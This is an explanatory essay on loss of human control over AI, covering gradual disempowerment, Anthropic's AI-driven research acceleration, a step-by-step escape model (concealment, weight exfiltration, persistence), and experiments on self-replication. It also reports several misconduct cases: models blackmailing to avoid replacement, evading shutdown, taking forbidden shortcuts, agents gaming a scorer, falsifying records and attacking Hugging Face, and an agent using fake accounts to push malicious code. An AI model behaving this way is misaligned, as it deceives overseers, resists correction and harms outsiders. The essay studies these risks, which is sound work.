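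Culture depends on people in a different way, because ideas have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading despite the harm it does to people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, an erratic persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, as an example of an idea that machines spread easily. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, and it is better evidence that personas can spread between models than that people are losing influence over culture. In a milder outcome, human culture would be in a position like that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art and media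 are flourishing in some ways while the societies around them make most of the decisions.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to historical work cited by Kulveit and colleagues, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing recruits. As their main evidence for what happens without that need, they point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, tax their people little and so have less reason to listen to them. Taxes on AI companies could provide the same kind of income. An automated police force would remove a further check on governments, because human officers can refuse an order and a government cannot risk antagonising all of them.

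Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to repair a failing economy, or a healthy culture to restrain the state, often moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the government instead regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains control over how they see the government. Giving voters more power over the state leaves it more exposed to AI-driven culture's influence on those voters. Influence also spreads between systems when nobody is attempting a repair. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. Nobody needs to plan any of this, and each step can benefit whoever takes it.

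Each step in the argument is plausible, but the empirical evidence for it is mostly analogies, and the oil analogy has a well-known exception. Norway was already a democracy when it grew rich on oil, and it has remained one. That suggests institutions built while a state still needs its people can survive for some time after that need weakens, though no state has yet been able to do without its people's labour altogether.

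### Which kind of power people would lose

"Disempowerment" can mean several things, and the argument supports some of them better than others. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Domination means that someone holds illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build a decent life for themselves, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Bales wrote about AI systems seizing power and excluded gradual routes, but the distinctions are just as useful here.

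Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide little. This is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Absolute disempowerment also includes incapacitation, and more has to go wrong for it to happen. AI-run businesses would have to outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and governments would have to fail to make up the difference. In the takeover scenarios that Bales examines, incapacitation becomes likely mainly if AI systems have goals so broad that no amount of resources satisfies them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, market competition drives the demand for resources, so the individual systems can have modest goals.

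Their argument about the state shows most directly how the majority could lose its influence to whoever owns and commands the machines, which is not the conclusion they emphasise. An automated police force and a treasury full of AI profits would let a government dominate its citizens, but the government's members could still be human. On Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised even if a single dictator makes every decision, because a human is still deciding. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners and commanders also handed over their decisions to AI.

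Kulveit and colleagues expect people in power to hand decisions to AI. They think politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and that financial markets may move too fast for any person to follow. The trial in which analysts kept the final say and still mostly followed their agent's coin flip gives this some support. But a result from 50 analysts with a dataset may not hold for a cabinet or a board of directors. People with a lot of power also have unusually strong reasons to guard it.

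### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies are a good place to look for these mechanisms because they have the best agents, fierce competition and staff who understand the technology. If people can keep control of delegated work anywhere, they should be able to there. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that the trend could eventually lead to a system that designs its own successor. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect rapid acceleration and a weaker human grasp of AI, while others see AI as a mundane addition to researchers' existing tools.

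METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that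 much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to messier work.

People at Anthropic still make many of the decisions. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the figure is the company's own measure. Researchers nominally lead the other three quarters or so, but they may still follow an agent's suggestions, as the analysts did. People also review code, and executives decide what to release and whom to let in to inspect. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, published by The Next Web, reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more. This makes review the step that a company under pressure has most reason to automate next. One employee quoted in Anthropic's essay described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've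 been up to anymore". This is a single anecdote, but that loss of understanding would make the work hard to take back.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a checkpoint for the whole company, a threshold for how much AI may speed up progress before the company must treat the risk as more serious. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered exceeding 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version, according to the same article. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible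 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. If the July models had crossed the line, the announcement came almost four months late. At METR's estimated pace, that delay equals about seven months of progress at the old rate. The checkpoint eventually worked, with outsiders watching, but a company can easily delay a warning that depends on whether 1.97 counts as 2.

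METR's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much a company would slow down if it took the work back. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, a company that stopped using AI in its research would fall back to about 1.2 times the old rate, a slowdown of nearly 40%. A rival that started level and kept using AI would be four or five months ahead after a year. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the slowdown would be less than a quarter. Both calculations assume that researchers still work as well without AI as they used to, and that they can understand code that Claude mostly wrote.

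That is a severe setback for a company in a close race, but it falls well short of "extremely costly or impossible". The setback would also be much smaller if competitors slowed down too. Anthropic likewise argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and says it would expect to slow down if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down while Anthropic was speeding up. The freight company's directors were in much the same position, except that Anthropic could still act alone and has chosen not to. How long it will be able to is less certain. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Benjamin Todd, also quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. If AI ever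 made research ten times faster, giving it up would reduce the pace by nine tenths.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly ask how ordinary business with AI would lead to a permanent loss of control. Bales, discussing AI takeover, says that if AI systems get what they want by trade instead of force, someone still has to explain why and how this trade would disempower people. Bales also notes that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, but leaves modelling this to another paper. Kulveit and colleagues don't provide the explanation either. They treat the tipping points beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open research question.

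They would reply that the parts of the mechanism are specific enough to observe. They propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. This makes the predicted direction of change testable, since a rising wage share or a falling AI share of corporate decisions would count against it. But without some estimate of where the tipping points lie, the argument shows only that human influence could decline a long way, not that it could never recover.

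AI systems that are aligned with their users should notice if those users are gradually losing power and warn them, but a warning only helps someone who can act on it. An honest adviser could have told the freight company's directors in the second year that they were losing the ability to set prices, and they might still have gone ahead because their competitors were doing the same. Bales suggests that aligned systems might also help prevent a takeover, since those that care about human flourishing might build safeguards against those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with the pace of competition, but they add that societies can drift while every AI system does exactly what its own user asked.

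Good advisers would probably still reduce the risk considerably. They could help rivals negotiate and verify a common limit, which the freight carriers and the AI laboratories lack. The objection is weakest where the people who would have to act profit from the drift, since an adviser loyal to them has no reason to argue for everyone else's interests.

People have handed over power many times before, to companies, experts and governments, without losing control for good. Bales takes up the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its benefit. It would be odd to say that this coach disempowers the players. But the coach needs players, and Kulveit and colleagues reply that every earlier delegate depended on people in the same way. Employees can strike, officials can stall, and even a totalitarian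 state needs people to staff its security forces. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the capital and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning the system that does the work may not be enough to keep control of it.

This reply is convincing only if AI can replace people almost everywhere, including in jobs where they could refuse to cooperate. Partial automation leaves workers a good deal of leverage. If an employer automates most of a plant, for example, the few people who maintain it can still disrupt production by striking. Labour's share of output had long been stable when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, which means that AI had not yet replaced people on that scale, although AI research is moving towards that point faster than most work.

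The last objection, which follows from Chin and colleagues' definition of control, is that people who can still reverse a handover have only become dependent on AI, as they are on electricity. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the usual ways of correcting course fail when change is gradual, so people may not recognise the harm until it is too late to undo. The freight company had no reason to find out that it was trapped until it tried to change its prices.

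That is a good reason not to infer control from the fact that nothing has gone wrong, but it doesn't make dependence the same as loss of control. Where someone can estimate how much would be lost by taking the work back, that estimate should settle whether control has been lost. For AI research at Anthropic, it currently supports the objection, because the company could take the work back if it accepted falling several months behind. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for the economy or the state.

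## What an agent must do to break free, and what laboratory tests show

The estimate that Anthropic could take back its research and fall only a few months behind assumes that its AI systems would let it. On the escape account, they would resist, and to succeed they would have to get many more things right than the freight company's agents did. The story of the laboratory agent that copied itself to an outside server leaves out most of the difficulty. The agent needed a reason to leave, and its copy needed a machine powerful enough to run it, a way to pay for the machine, and a way to survive once the staff started looking.

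### Seven steps and their product

An escape that ends in loss of control requires roughly the steps below. The last column gives an invented probability that the agent completes each step, assuming it has completed all the earlier ones.

| Step | What it requires | Why it might fail | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conflicting goal | The agent pursues something its operators would stop, strongly enough to act against them | Training may produce no such goal, or one too weak or short-lived to be worth the risk | 10% |
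| Awareness of oversight | It knows that people can watch and stop it, and roughly how | It misjudges what they can see, or never considers the matter | 80% |
| Concealment | Its messages, written reasoning and recorded actions all look innocent | Long plans leave many traces, and one slip can expose them | 50% |
| Leaving the permitted environment | It gets out of the sandbox and takes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | The files are very large and the developer guards them | 30% |
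| Computing power and money | It finds suitable chips and can pay for them or take them over | Few machines within reach have such chips | 50% |
| Persisting | The copy survives crashes, unpaid bills and curious administrators | Nobody is there to repair it | 50% |
| Resisting recovery | Copies outlast a deliberate search by the developer, hosting companies and governments | Searchers can disconnect machines and close accounts | 20% |

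Multiplying the column gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0006, or six in ten thousand. By these estimates, the whole escape is very unlikely even though each step has at least a 10% chance of success. Halving any factor halves the result, so a defence at one step is worth having even if the agent is good at all the others.

But multiplying the probabilities of each step can mislead. The result is correct only if each figure is conditional on success at the earlier steps, and it is easier to estimate how an average agent would do at each one. Agents that get out of a sandbox are more capable than average. Suppose one agent in ten has a 90% chance at each of the last four steps. Those agents get through all four 66% of the time, so the overall chance of completing those steps is at least 6.6%, even if every other agent fails. Multiplying the table's figures for the same steps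 gives 1.5%.

The product also covers only one route. A model whose weights are already public would not need to steal them. A human sympathiser could supply the computing power. An agent could also set up a rogue deployment, running copies on its own developer's machines without the operators' knowledge or authority. Each extra route raises the overall probability, as do repeated attempts by many agents. But a failed attempt can alert the operators and make the next one harder, so it would also be wrong to treat attempts as independent.

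### Why an agent might seek power

The first step is the most disputed. The usual argument for it is that money, computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal. An agent that has to win a contract can't do so after someone switches it off, whether or not it cares about existing. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. They call the resulting behaviour power-seeking, which means that an agent acquires resources, preserves itself or resists correction because doing so helps it achieve some other goal.

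In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this idea is too loose on its own, including in his own earlier work. He sets out three groups of conditions. First, an agent must choose its actions by making and comparing plans, carry its plans through, and consider plans that involve going rogue. Second, it must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Third, going rogue must be the better choice overall, given everything the agent cares about.

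For this last condition, Carlsmith compares the best rogue option with the best option within the rules. One can write the comparison as an inequality, with *p* as the chance of success:

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Ambition is how much the agent values the power it would gain, and inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing. Satisfaction is how much it values staying within the rules. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Suppose her ambition is 10, her inhibition 4, her failure aversion 6 and her satisfaction 3. At even odds, the expected value of trying to steal is 0, which is less than her satisfaction of 3, so she stays honest. If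 the odds rise to 95% and her motivations stay the same, the expected value is 5.4, so she steals.

Carlsmith uses this to explain why the classic argument for AI takeover seemed so strong. The argument assumed a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and if its inhibitions rule out one route, it can probably find another, so even slight ambition may be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thinks the argument is much less clear for systems without that advantage.

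Critics object that trained models need not pursue goals in this way. A model could be more like a collection of habits learned from human writing and feedback than a planner with an aim. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if agents do pursue goals. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals, but the agent may also value respecting people's wishes, so nobody can predict what it will do without knowing how much importance it gives each goal. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have, so the argument needs further assumptions to show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were leading to a catastrophe.

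Carlsmith answers the doubt about planning by arguing that companies are building planners on purpose. An assistant that can run a company or finish a week-long project has to make plans, stick to them and care about results. He is less sure about time horizons, meaning how far ahead an agent's concerns reach. He sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the distant future, though a model might come to do so by accident, for instance by learning to minimise harm no matter how far in the future it occurs. He also thinks people could get a lot of useful work from systems that lack some of these traits.

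This answers the objection about habits fairly well, but not Thorstad's point about mixed goals. Carlsmith largely accepts that point, since he includes inhibition and satisfaction to represent an agent's other values. Both need to know what particular agents value and what options they have, which they can't learn from theory. Thorstad's point about catastrophe also matters less for smaller escapes, because an agent could dodge a shutdown just to finish its task, with no prospect of catastrophe to deter it.

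### How good the evidence was up to mid-2025

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies that researchers often cite in support of the escape account. They assessed how well each study tests for eight properties that an AI would need to seek power against its developers' will. For each property, three team members rated each study's construct validity (whether the test measures the property at all), content validity (whether it covers the property's important aspects) and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the test).

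The raters scored each study's evidence on a property as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". The majority decided, except that a single "insufficient" was enough for the evidence to be labelled "speculative". Otherwise, the property was labelled "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the finding, if most scores were "caution", and "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" if at least two were "reasonable". Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies on each property.

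| Property | Findings for / against | Judgement | With stricter / more lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the intended one only in training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
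| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by a route the designers did not intend) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
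| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies disagreed. Three findings supported situational awareness and three went against it, but the best-designed study of all, rated "reasonable" for both construct and content validity, found that models failed its tests. The positive studies could not rule out that models had memorised public test questions. Strategic deception had the broadest support and was the only property still rated weakly plausible under stricter scoring.

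Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence and its direction, not a probability. An AI system could be quite likely to have a property that still got a low grade because nobody had tested it under realistic conditions. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties ever will be, since responsible researchers can't release an agent to see whether it escapes.

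The labels are also less informative about differences between properties than the table suggests. About 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", so most studies were bound to fall into one of the two "weakly" categories. All three raters agreed on 60% of scores, and their disagreements were nearly always between neighbouring grades. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

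The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so its grades are out of date. It also leaves out passive and delegated loss of control, so it doesn't compare escape with delegation. Uuk and colleagues don't calculate an overall figure from the eight properties, because no validated model shows how the properties combine. Replacing the invented chances in the seven-step table with measured ones would run into the same problem.

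### Tests of replication

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems made a separate, working copy of themselves when told to. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each system ten trials, with no detailed instructions and no human help. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 70% for one with 123 billion. In some cases, a system detected a planned shutdown while doing an unrelated task and copied itself without explicit instructions.

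The systems already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, and they ran on models small enough to move easily. The experiment therefore tested whether they could install a copy, which is one part of an escape. The opposing study, RepliBench, tested separate skills such as obtaining resources and found that models fell short on some of them. The two results are compatible because a system that is good at installing software may still be bad at obtaining a server.

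*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes a newer experiment in which agents also had to hack into a server before setting up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse. Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting refusals as failures would lower its rate to 15%. In a separate run, a small model with public weights copied itself to three more machines one after another, across three continents, in under three hours.

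These targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers supplied its address. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of a smaller public model because they had no access to their own. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. A rogue frontier model would also need to steal or recreate its own weights, and perhaps find specialised hardware to run them.

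Even so, AI can clearly replicate itself against weak targets when someone tells it to, so that ability is no longer speculative. The jump from 6% to 81% took nine months. Persistence may also be easier than the table of steps suggests. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

Whether AI systems would do this on their own initiative is a separate question. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute covers tests of simplified self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, the institute measured a rise in ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take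 its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

### Tests of blackmail and shutdown resistance

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from 2025, is the best-known experiment on what models will do to protect themselves or their goals. Researchers gave models the role of Alex, an agent that handled email at a fictional company and had the goal of serving American interests. From the emails, Alex could learn that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared the company's new aims, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers and counted how often each model attempted blackmail.

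Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. They also tested the threat of replacement alone, with no assigned goal and a successor that had the same priorities. GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to zero and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 65% to 1%, but Opus 4 fell only to 86%. For some models, self-preservation seems to have been a means to the goal they had been given, as the theory of instrumental convergence would suggest, but Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even without an assigned goal. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its rate from 96% to 37%.

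These rates don't predict how often agents would blackmail people at work, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make its own models misbehave. It had also closed off the honest alternatives by making the executive's superiors unreachable and implying that persuasion had already failed. In terms of Carlsmith's inequality, this made satisfaction very low. The experiment does show that safety training at the time didn't reliably stop models from doing serious harm when the alternative was to fail.

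Anthropic has since worked on this failure in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up the original experiment, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward have not blackmailed anyone in testing. Teaching the models principles together with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures by frontier agents, including sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling.

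In laboratory tests, models' resistance to shutdown has depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. Thorstad discusses a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Models driven by self-preservation should have resisted more after that message, so confusion about the instructions better explains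 most of the original result. It explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, since the model still resisted in 67% of runs after an instruction was clarified.

Agents misbehave less in less contrived tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or tampering with shutdown controls. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

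The researchers varied the conditions to find out why. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, while describing the task as critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it less often if it didn't help with the task, so usefulness was part of the reason. Typically, the agent tried the official procedure, got stuck, then broke the rule. One agent's final report described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't think such statements establish deliberate deception. They found no direct evidence of agents planning coherently against their users. The results fit the start of Carlsmith's account, in which agents do what is useful for a goal, but these agents acted to finish a task and showed no sign of seeking power beyond it.

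The low rates are less reassuring if the models recognised the tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear mentions of a possible test in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, but such a search misses anything an agent doesn't write down. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 500 times and told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. What a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if newer models also behave better when they recognise a test, their perfect scores on such a well-known scenario are weak evidence of what they would do in real work.

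## What agents did when they broke out in 2026

In July 2026, two organisations accidentally came close to running the kind of realistic escape test that Uuk and colleagues thought no responsible researcher would attempt. In both cases, agents attacked outsiders without being told to. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used fake accounts to push malicious code on a stranger.

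### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a target program with one specified flaw. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions said that any other method would fail. But an estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to break in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough budget to run for days.

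*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

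The agents installed software from a shared internal store that didn't keep its users apart. One agent noticed others using the store. Late on 8 July, it concluded that its task was impossible and left them a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

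As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have stopped there, because OpenAI's scoring would have accepted a calculated flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it.

On 9 July, an agent with a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began handing out work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents built modified versions of their target programs that were easier to attack, and looked for ways to interfere with the scoring. They also developed rules for sharing equipment, including holds and vetoes, though one agent gave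 the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on them. Hundreds of agents left their other tasks to help, and over 90% of the 533 then active on the board joined the attack.

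At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and cared less about stealing solutions, since many were already confident that their task had no solution. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help everyone on the board cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination, but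 the investigation did not cover training. Some agents also falsified small parts of their own records, apparently to fool the automated scorer.

Several agents gave up their chances of passing to help the others. They ran experiments likely to crash their own task, or ended their run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. One did so with a very large budget left, after others had urged it to, and reasoned that its chances were probably near zero. This doesn't fit the simplest version of instrumental convergence, in which every agent protects its own existence. These agents seem to have valued a passing score, their own or another agent's, more than continuing to run.

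The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them about $400,000 in computing credits, which they spent on AI agents to help read the material.

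But OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and the investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. Their agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The order of events is therefore much better established than the reasons for them. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

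### Fake accounts in a British safety test

The second incident involved fewer agents, but more people have tried to explain it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was normal practice for measuring what a model can do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

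In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a public software project, submitted a malicious change to their code, and created several fake accounts to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the earliest of the 19 actions, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases people's vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

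One defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought these people were part of the exercise, since its own notes called them "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the institute by replaying the incident. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced its misleading terms with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model carry on, while a simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions. In others they asked it about the maintainer.

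With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

Mythos 5 kept attacking in the replays once it had plenty of information, so missing information can't be the only reason it attacked. The replays don't rule out motivated reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably convinced itself that the target was simulated. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments for saying no. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign of a planted target, though many human programmers keep one. In 12% of its answers, it counted the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was fake. All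 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of general ability doesn't explain them.

One reason for caution is that the replays counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Other models also attacked after saying that the attack would harm a real person, but when asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A model's answer to a direct question may also have little connection to what drives its actions during a long task.

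The researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was more widespread. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
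| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

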